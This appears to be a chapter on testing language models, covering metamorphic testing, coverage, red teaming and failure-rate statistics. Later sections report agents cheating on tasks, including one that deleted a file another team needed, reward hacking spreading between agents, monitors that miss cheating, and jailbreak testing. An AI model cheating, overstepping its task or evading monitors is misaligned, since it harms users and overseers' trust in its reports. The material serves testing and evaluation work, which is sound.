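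The figures are also out of date. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems from the same benchmark and let them revise each draft up to twice. GPT-5.5 was semantically correct in 93 percent of cases, or 98 percent with a worked example in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 was correct every time.

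On harder problems, written in a version of PDDL that includes time and numerical quantities, automatic checks accepted 93 to 100 percent of these two models' translations, but only 7 to 25 percent matched the reference. The comparison allows for renamed objects but not for other equivalent wordings, so the true share of correct translations is unknown. Outside a benchmark, users have no reference to compare with.

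Rosa and colleagues also used a language model, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini in their main experiments, as a critic to catch unfaithful translations. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic rejected 4 of the 7 unfaithful translations and 8 of the 17 faithful ones, so *d* is 57 percent and *f* is 47 percent. These rates are too close together for the correction formula to be of much use.

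Results for temporal logic are similar. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and judged 450 formulas by hand. Depending on the model, 63 to 83 percent were correct at the first attempt. Only 2 formulas had syntax errors, but 32 left out part of the requirement and 23 could be true even when the system violated the requirement.

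One requirement allowed manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions. A typical wrong formula stated that whenever the automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, override is permitted at the next step. This plausible-looking formula doesn't restrict what happens when one of the conditions holds. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the formula allows override in the cases where the requirement forbids it. A verifier using this formula could correctly report no violation while the system did what the requirement prohibits.

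Everyday words cause similar trouble. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a study of 112 aerospace requirements, gives an example in which GPT-4o treated "unless" as a plain "not" when the engineers meant "until this happens".

### What cheap proofs change

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program called a kernel checks every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

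Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files of the proof and that a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. So people had to read only the statement of the theorem, not the 17 million lines of the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months earlier, and experts had examined the version in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Checks with two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement exactly.

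Ordinary researchers can now produce machine-checked proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded to faults found in August 2026 in its kernel, the component that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency.

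A valid proof is of little use if it proves a different statement from the one in the paper, so the formal statement needs to be checked separately. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs further tests before it counts as evidence for a theorem, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on these papers.

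Proof that takes little effort helps with language models wherever someone can state the property formally. If the chatbot's model writes a new program for calculating fines, the library's written rule is already precise enough to state this way. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can check that the program follows the rule for all inputs. Dantas and colleagues report that one tool completed 86 percent of the proofs in a Dafny benchmark.

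No formula defines harmlessness. A proof that a harm classifier's score stays below 0.5 would show only how the classifier scores the model's outputs, which could still be harmful. Even a precise statement about a large model may be infeasible to prove, since there may be no short argument that explains the model's behaviour.

### A correct check of the wrong requirement

Suppose the library decides that its chatbot must never disclose anyone's borrowing history, and a reliable oracle finds no violations. Then a borrower asks for a list of her own past loans, and the chatbot refuses. The requirement makes no exception for people asking about their own records, and an oracle that checks only the response cannot distinguish her from a stranger. Further testing with the same oracle would not reveal the problem, because the refusal meets the requirement.

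Validation requires people who know the setting, most of whom cannot read a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in words, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An explanation can repeat the model's misunderstanding, so concrete cases are a safer test. An engineer who saw a timeline with manual override on during one of the two forbidden conditions could reject it without knowing any temporal logic.

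## Testing without known right answers

The oracles described so far check one response at a time. For many questions that readers ask the library's chatbot, no such oracle exists because nobody has written down the right answers. Testers can still find faults by comparing the chatbot's responses to related questions. They also need ways to assess what their tests have not covered and to search for failures that ordinary questions do not trigger.

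### The four parts of a test

A test needs an input generator, a system to run, an oracle, and a coverage measure, which estimates how much of the system's behaviour the inputs have exercised. Each part is harder to supply for a chatbot than for a conventional program.

| Part | The program that calculates fines | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Input generator | Numbers of days, including those around the 25-day limit | Text is plentiful, but rewriting a question may change its meaning by accident |
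| System | Gives the same fine every time | May answer the same question differently, and changes when developers update it |
| Oracle | The tester works out the fine by hand | Several answers may be acceptable, and nobody has labelled most of them |
| Coverage measure | The share of the program's lines that the tests run | Almost every prompt runs the same lines, so the share means little |

The missing oracle is usually the most expensive problem. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that developers who use a ready-made model need no labelled training data, so they usually have no labelled test data either. Labelling enough inputs by hand is rarely feasible, because failures can be so sparse that a tester may need millions of inputs to find one.

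### Metamorphic testing

Even when testers don't know the correct answer for a given input, they often know how the answers for two inputs should be related. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so if a program returns different squares for 7,919 and −7,919, at least one is wrong. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed this approach, called metamorphic testing, in 1998, and Terragni reports that Meta, NASA and Google have used it.

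Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the formal definition. For a system *f* and two or more inputs, a metamorphic relation is an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Rᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For paraphrasing, Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The tester starts with a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input that satisfies Rᵢ, and runs the system on both. If Rₒ does not hold, the test reports a violation. The task instruction stays the same in both runs, and only the material changes.

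In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe their testing tool and give an example from GPT-4o. The model was given the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form. It was told to use only that sentence, and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. It wrote "unknown". When the tool added spaces to the text, which should make no difference, the model answered "cirque".

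The tool detected the fault without access to the right answer. A person has to read the sentence to decide which answer was right. It describes where glaciers form but not what they form, so "unknown" was correct. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the model was supposed to answer from the sentence alone.

Some relations require the answer to change. If a reader tells the library's chatbot that a book is four days late instead of three, the fine should rise by 20 cents. Testing this relation would expose a chatbot that charges 50 cents a day, which a paraphrase test would miss if the chatbot applied the wrong rate every time. Neither test would expose a chatbot that adds a dollar to every fine.

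### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. They drew 1,000 examples for each task and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, and the open model Hermes 2. They used ordinary code to make simple changes, such as adding typing errors, and Hermes 2 to write the paraphrases.

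The study ran 561,267 tests, and about 18 percent reported a violation. The rate was 14 percent for GPT-4, 18 percent for Llama 3.1 and 21 percent for Hermes 2. It varied much more between metamorphic relations, from 0 to 80 percent. The highest rate came from swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the relationship the model names.

Many violations were false alarms. The researchers checked 937 of them by hand (967 by another count in the same paper) and judged about 60 percent to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, a step meant to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms arose when the tool compared free-text answers. It scored their similarity with a small language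 model, which sometimes rated "unknown" as different from other ways of saying that the answer was not known.

Together, the two percentages suggest that about 11 percent of the tests exposed a real fault. The estimate is rough because the researchers checked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, regardless of how common violations were there.

The study's datasets came with correct answers, so its results also show how much metamorphic testing misses. They are clearest for the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, because the model must choose one of three fixed labels and the comparison is exact. The model's answer to the source input was wrong in about 29 percent of these tests, but its answers violated the relation in only about a fifth of those cases. In another 13 percent of the tests, the answer to the source input was right but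 the test still reported a violation, revealing faults that labels for the source inputs alone would have missed.

Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times each to see whether chance explained the violations. Twenty-eight percent of the tests failed in all ten runs, and 62 percent failed in at least six. The researchers concluded that randomness was not a major concern. That conclusion seems too strong, since more than a third of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer. The researchers also did not repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another run.

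### Newer models and new kinds of relation

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates cannot be applied to current models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies found by the end of April 2026. It also describes a preliminary evaluation in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their yes-or-no answers after small edits to the input, in some settings more than 30 percent of the time. Later models have replaced these two as well, so testers who need a current model's failure rate have to measure it.

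The survey's more lasting contribution is its account of relations for systems that do more than answer a single question. For conversations, testers shuffle, remove or duplicate earlier turns. For agents, they compare the resulting state of the world instead of the text. If a reader asks the library's agent to renew two books, naming them in the opposite order should not change either book's new due date. Another method checks whether robot planners waste effort. If a changed scene leads the planner to a more efficient route that was also possible in the original scene, the first plan was not the best one.

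Zheng and colleagues also point out that a model can pass consistency tests by repeating the same false claim in every wording. One remedy is to use logical rules to derive new facts from those in a knowledge base. If the knowledge base records that one town is north of another, the reverse statement must be false, and a tester can ask the model about both. This gives testers known right answers again, but only for subjects that the knowledge base covers.

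Language models can also propose relations, which saves work, but some plausible proposals are invalid, so the survey recommends that experts review them. It also recommends running each pair of inputs repeatedly, since many studies run them only once or a few times. Confidence intervals can then show how much of a difference is due to chance.

Terragni suggests checking a fixed set of relations whenever the model or the prompt changes, to watch for a rise in the failure rate. False alarms matter less here than in a one-off test because, if the tester reuses the same rewritten inputs, a bad rewrite is present both before and after the change and is less likely to explain a sudden rise.

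### Coverage measures from neural-network testing

A tester also has to decide when to stop. In conventional software, statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. It gives a useful minimum, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the counterpart of statement coverage for neural networks. A neuron is a unit in the network that computes a number, its activation, for each input. With a threshold *t* that the tester chooses:

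neuron coverage = neurons whose activation exceeds *t* for at least one test input / all neurons

On a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, *DeepXplore* measured neuron coverage of 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent in three networks. One later, finer measure divides the range of activations each neuron showed on the training data into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts activations outside that range.

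The analogy with statement coverage is weak. A faulty line of code has a definite location, whereas a network's mistake usually arises from many neurons acting together, all of which may have been active in earlier tests. Studies of image classifiers and similar networks bear this out:

- *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage was largely unrelated to how well networks withstood altered inputs.
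- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Under one elaborate measure, sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered to cause mistakes (a correlation of −0.54).
- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

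In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that searches guided by coverage were less effective than searches guided by gradients, which use the network's calculations to find the most damaging change. However, retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided searches had found. Coverage-guided searches may therefore find different faults, even if they find fewer.

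In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage tracks faults in language models, from BERT to a version of Llama with 7 billion weights. In the main classification experiment, they made small edits to 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. Some edits left the model's answer unchanged and others made it wrong. If coverage tracked faults, adding the texts that caused mistakes should have raised it much more than adding the harmless ones. In the GPT-2 and Llama group, harmless edits raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and harmful edits by 22.1. Across all measures and models, the average difference in favor of the harmful edits was only 0.32 percent.

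Coverage was better at measuring variety. It was higher for the more varied test set in 44 of 56 comparisons, and for the set with better-balanced categories in 30 of 33. A low score can therefore indicate that the inputs are too alike, but a high score is little evidence that they would expose faults.

### Generating tests automatically

Fuzzing generates tests by automatically making many changes to existing inputs. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the program keeps any changed input that raises coverage and changes it further. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 new inputs from 1,000 texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes produced 1,589 inputs that made the classifiers err. Guiding the changes with a single coverage measure raised this number to between 1,604 and 1,815, and using three measures together raised it to 2,045.

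That is 29 percent more failures from the same number of inputs. Measuring coverage takes computing time, though, and an unguided search could use that time to try more inputs. On tasks that generate text, the search guided by all three measures took more than two hours.

Explanations of a model's decisions can also guide the search. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, first estimate how much each word influences the model's answer, for example by hiding the words one at a time. A language model then weakens or removes the most influential word, or inserts a distracting one. Because such edits can change the meaning, a filter accepts a rewrite only if the two versions imply each other, according to a separate model, and the new wording is not much less natural than the old.

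This method produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simple editing rules did. The failures showed that the models relied too heavily on names and formatting. The models were small classifiers with at most 500 million weights, so the gain may differ for a large general model.

The filter is also the method's weak point. In one of the paper's examples, "a fresh perspective" becomes "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a model that rates the second version as less favourable is arguably right. Human annotators agreed with most of the rewrites the filter accepted, but anyone using the method for another task would need to repeat that check.

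### Coverage measures for language models

Neuron coverage treats every neuron alike, although most are irrelevant to any particular kind of failure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose measures for one purpose, testing whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it produce harmful content it should refuse. They run a small calibration set of harmful prompts through the model and find the main directions in which its internal values vary. For a new prompt *x*, the strength of direction *j* is:

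fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the list of internal values at one layer, μ₀ is its average over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. Six scores measure how well a test set covers the individual directions and their combinations. The scores are meant to rise with effective jailbreaks but not with reworded or harmless prompts. Wei and colleagues report that their scores meet these aims, and that measures based on single neurons do not separate useful tests from redundant or invalid ones.

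The method requires access to the model's internal values, and its results depend on the calibration set. If that set omits a kind of harm, the method might still score well on a test set that also omits it.

Another approach measures how much of the written requirements the tests cover. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests of code that a language model has written, not to tests of the model itself. In one example, the model is prompted to write a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. If the model omits the last requirement, two ordinary tests can run every line of the faulty program without revealing the omission, because no line implements the missing rule.

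To match tests with requirements, the method measures how surprising a language model finds a test *T*, given the prompt's requirements *R*. It then makes the model pay more attention to one requirement, Rᵢ, and measures the surprise *H* again. The requirement counts as covered if the surprise falls by enough:

H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ, where τ is zero or negative

Tests generated with this guidance revealed 49 and 57 percent of the faults in two benchmarks, compared with 18 and 24 percent for tests guided by code coverage.

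A tester could apply the same idea by hand to the library's chatbot by listing every rule in its instructions and making sure at least one test exercises each. This would expose forgotten rules but not the Sunday fines, because nobody had written a rule about Sundays.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model fail. The useful result is a failure that someone can reproduce.

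Human red teams use their judgement and their knowledge of the subject and of earlier failures, adapting each message to the system's last response. They can also notice problems that no test measures, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic update. They return records of their conversations, often with an opinion on how serious each failure is. The work is slow and hard to repeat, and a team with different experience may find different faults.

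Automated red teaming replaces the human attacker with a program, often another language model. The program proposes prompts, the system under test responds, and an oracle scores the responses. The program then varies the prompts that came closest to a violation and repeats the process. Testers who have the weights of the model under test can use gradients to guide the changes, while with black-box access the program has only the responses and their scores. Automated red teaming can produce thousands of failing prompts, which developers can rerun on the next version.

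A search that rewards high scores also finds responses that the oracle wrongly flags, so the share of false alarms can be much higher than the oracle's error rate on ordinary responses would suggest. A thousand failing prompts may also all expose the same weakness. And because the search selects prompts that are likely to cause failures, a 30 percent failure rate among them does not mean that 30 percent of users' conversations will go wrong.

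A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because failures may lie among inputs it did not cover. Maloyan's search for backdoor triggers, for example, missed most of the real ones. Similarly, Wei and colleagues note that resisting a fixed set of attack prompts does not guarantee safety against other kinds of harm. If the set is public, developers may also have trained the model on it.

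If testers draw prompts at random from real use and see no failures, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They cannot calculate this limit from red-team prompts, because those are not a random sample of what users or future attackers will type.

Comparing the failures found by two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose each team finds 20 failures, and only 2 appear on both lists. The second team has found a tenth of the first team's failures. If its 20 failures are also about a tenth of all failures, there are about 200 in total. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate, and others can judge the result only from a record of who searched, for how long, with what access and with which oracle.

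## Estimating how often a model fails

A red team can show that the library's chatbot sometimes fails, but the library also needs to know how often. Testers can estimate this by drawing prompts at random from real use, running each one once and counting the failures. Another random sample would give a slightly different count, so they report a confidence interval around the measured rate. If they repeated the test many times, computing a 95 percent interval each time, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

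### From a count to an interval

The usual method for failure counts dates from 1934 and takes its name from the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The probability of exactly *k* failures is:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail. If a tester observes *x* failures, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the value of *p* at which *x* or more failures would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper end is the value at which *x* or fewer failures would have that probability. Ten failures in 10,000 trials, a measured rate of 0.1 percent, give an interval from 0.048 to 0.18 percent.

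If the tester observes no failures, the lower end is zero and only the upper end is informative. A model that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version that replaces 0.05 with 0.025, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n.

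After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0998 percent, or about 1 in 1,000. If the model answers ten million requests a day, the tester cannot rule out nearly 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 100 |
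| 30,000,000 | 0.000010% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm each failure does, which developers have to weigh before releasing a model.

The tester must also choose *n* before starting. Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval for one prompt as samples accumulated. They saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, which made the ends of the interval jump. A tester who watched such a plot and stopped just before a jump would report a bound that was too low more often than the stated 5 percent.

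### Prompts that differ from real use

The bound applies only to the kind of prompts the tester sampled. Suppose a tenth of the library's readers write in a language missing from the 3,000 test prompts. The chatbot could fail every time in that language, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 10.1 percent.

Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok 3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards, and estimated how often other models would comply. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful response. The riskiest rewording raised the estimate to 19 percent. When the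 researchers sampled responses to the riskiest rewordings in the ordinary way, harmful ones did appear sooner.

A tester who uses only one wording per topic can measure the failure rate for that wording precisely and still have a poor estimate for the topic as a whole. Testers can address this by sampling real requests, where privacy rules allow, or by drawing many wordings in roughly the proportions that users would use them.

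### Oracles that miss failures

The bound, like a measured rate, has to be divided by the detection rate to account for missed failures. If the checker catches 60 percent of failures, 3,000 trials without a flag limit the true rate to 0.1 percent / 0.6, or about 0.17 percent. If the detection rate is unknown, the trials put no bound on the true rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheat in its evaluations by using an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. The institute checked the monitor against known examples of cheating but accepted that it might still miss some, so it presented its results as lower-bound estimates. They are lower bounds only if the monitor produces fewer false alarms than misses. Users deciding whether to trust a model need an upper bound, which these estimates do not provide.

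*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so a program can tell whether an agent took one without relying on human inspectors or language-model judges. This check is reliable for the planted opportunities, but an agent might still find another way to cheat.

### Repeated runs of the same task

The bound also assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one task are usually not independent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,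 2026), Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one example of cheating, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Suppose a model cheated in 4 percent of its runs across 25 scenarios. It may have cheated in 4 percent of the runs of every scenario, or in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the tester would learn nothing from running each scenario a hundred more times, because the rate would stay at 4 percent. The tester still wouldn't know how many such scenarios another set of 25 would contain, and only testing new scenarios can reduce that uncertainty.

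Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If each scenario has *m* runs, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then:

effective trials = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A simpler test might run each of 25 scenarios five times, for 125 runs in all. If the runs are independent, ρ is 0 and they count as 125 trials. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 42 independent trials. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, ρ is 1 and they are equivalent to 25. If the model never cheated in any run, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4 percent when ρ is 0 and 11.3 percent when ρ is 1.

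Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent. That is narrow enough to distinguish the model from Gemini 3.8 Flash. By the same standard, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1 percent, could easily be chance. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scores compare models on those tasks but do not measure how often an agent will cheat on users' tasks.

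Failures can depend on each other after release as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, so a rate measured on single agents would be far too low for a team. Failures that spread this way also arrive in clusters. An average of ten a day could mean ten every day or several thousand on one day, and a cluster may be much harder to fix.

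### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Even when all the assumptions hold, ordinary sampling is slow at finding rare failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave a harmful response to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 responses per request sampled at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful response to 74 percent of them. For Olmo 3, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

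Some of this increase may come from the oracle, a small model trained to grade harmfulness. If it wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail at least once on 63 percent of the requests.

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed. The tester samples from a version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

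1. They make a less safe version by adjusting the model's internal values as it runs, so that it refuses less often.
2. They draw *k* responses to the prompt from this version, and the oracle marks each as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
3. They calculate the probability of each response under the original model, *p*, and under the less safe one, *q*. Each is a product of next-token probabilities.
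4. They weight each harmful response by p/q and average over all *k* responses:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives harmful responses with probability 0.0001 and the less safe version with probability 0.05. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95 percent of the time, while 500 from the less safe version would contain about 25. If each harmful response has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.002, the estimated probability for the original model is 25 × 0.002 / 500, or 0.0001.

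In practice, the weights vary, which can make the estimate inaccurate. If the original model has a kind of harmful response that the less safe version almost never produces, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. A sample that includes it will give it a very large weight. Making the model less safe produces more failures but also moves it further from the original, so the weights vary more.

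Angell and colleagues limit the mismatch in two ways. They blend some of the original model's probabilities into each next-token distribution, and they use the less safe version to generate only the opening tokens and the original to generate the rest. They tune the strength of each adjustment on a tenth of the requests and use the same settings for the others.

The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and saved the most samples where failures were rarest.

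This check is imprecise when failures are rare. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference sample contains about one failure, and one failure in 10,000 trials gives an interval from 0.00025 to 0.056 percent. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no failures in the reference sample. Their estimates for some prompts go as low as 5 in a trillion, and the comparison does not confirm figures that small. The method needs the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single requests to models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

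### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into stages that are each fairly likely, measuring the chance of reaching each stage from the one before, and multiplying those chances. For example, a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row about once in a billion attempts. Waiting for such runs is impractical, but the chance of one more head is easy to measure, and multiplying it across 30 flips gives the probability of the run.

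Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied it to a simple kind of failure. The model always picks its most likely token, the input is random, and the failure is that one particular token comes out on top. Their method works on the model's internal values near its last layer instead of on text. Each set of values gets a score, the margin by which the target token leads or trails its closest rival. The program then proceeds as follows:

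1. Start with a large number of sets of internal values, drawn from a distribution fitted to those that real inputs produce.
2. Set a threshold that a fair share of the sets pass, and record that share.
3. Discard the sets below the threshold and copy the survivors to replace them.
4. Change the copies slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes a score back below the threshold.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the point where the target token wins, then multiply the recorded shares.

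If half the sets pass each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion.

Parulekar and Liu tested events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, on models with one, two and four layers. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over input text often found no triggering input, so it estimated zero. A faster method, which mixes parts of different internal values as if they were independent, tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting gave estimates closest to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token than those of the faster method. Across the methods, the spread of errors was between 0.6 and 3.1, apparently in powers of ten, which would mean a typical error of a factor of 4 at best and more than 1,000 at worst.

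The better method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the competing method that overestimated scored better than splitting. A developer deciding whether a failure is rare enough to ignore might reasonably prefer that method.

Splitting replaces billions of trials with a sequence of easier ones, but its stages must run in order, and it takes more computation than the faster alternative. It may also find internal values that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe the result as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate, and nobody has shown that the method works on models of the size people use.

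### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Developers also want to know about prompts they have not tested. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If users send *n* prompts drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is:

P(worst prompt exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 1,000 makes the chatbot fail more than 10 percent of the time, a test of 200 prompts has an 82 percent chance of including no such prompts, while 5,000 prompts from users have a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The tester therefore has to estimate *F* beyond the worst prompt in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides curves for extrapolating from the highest observed values.

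Jones and colleagues had used this approach in 2025, but measuring each prompt's failure probability directly would have taken too many samples, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful text instead. Angell and colleagues replaced this with their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly divided their 7,725 reworded requests, used 30 percent to make the forecast and compared it with the other 70 percent. The forecast was reliable at several values of τ.

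The test was fairly easy. With 25 wordings of each request, a random split almost always puts some wordings of the same request in both groups, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly rewordings of requests already in the first group. The second group was also only a little over twice the size of the first, whereas a developer would be extrapolating from thousands of prompts to millions. Holding back every wording of some requests would make the test harder.

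### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Testers can issue a statistical certificate if they describe a distribution of prompts precisely enough for a program to sample from it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. The program starts from a graph, a set of items with links between related ones. It picks connected items at random, inserts them into sentence templates and sends the resulting prompt to the model. After *N* prompts, it counts the acceptable responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

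Earlier researchers wrote separate programs to certify fairness, reading comprehension, safety in long conversations and agents' choice of tools. Lumos can express all of these programs in a common form. For conversations, each item in the graph is a question that might draw out harmful content, and links join questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph becomes a conversation, which fails if any response is harmful. The turns within a conversation depend on one another, but the trials remain independent because each one is a whole conversation.

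One certificate gives a probability of at most 10 percent that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, responds safely as a driving assistant for right turns in the rain. Another certificate gives, with 95 percent confidence, at least a 24 percent chance that Qwen3 with 4 billion weights reveals private email information. For the second certificate, the BEAVER verifier bounds the model's whole output distribution for each sampled prompt, and this calculation needs no sampling assumption.

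A 95 percent certificate gives an interval for the true rate of acceptable responses, calculated by a method that misses the true rate in at most 5 percent of repeated tests. It applies only to the version of the model tested, the program that drew the prompts and the oracle that judged the responses. It does not limit the failure rate on any particular prompt, so a model with a certified failure rate below 1 percent may still fail every time on one prompt in 200.

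The program draws the prompts itself, so it can guarantee that they are independent. But their resemblance to real use depends entirely on the graph and templates someone wrote. For example, the 24 percent figure comes from prompts designed to extract private information, not from ordinary use.

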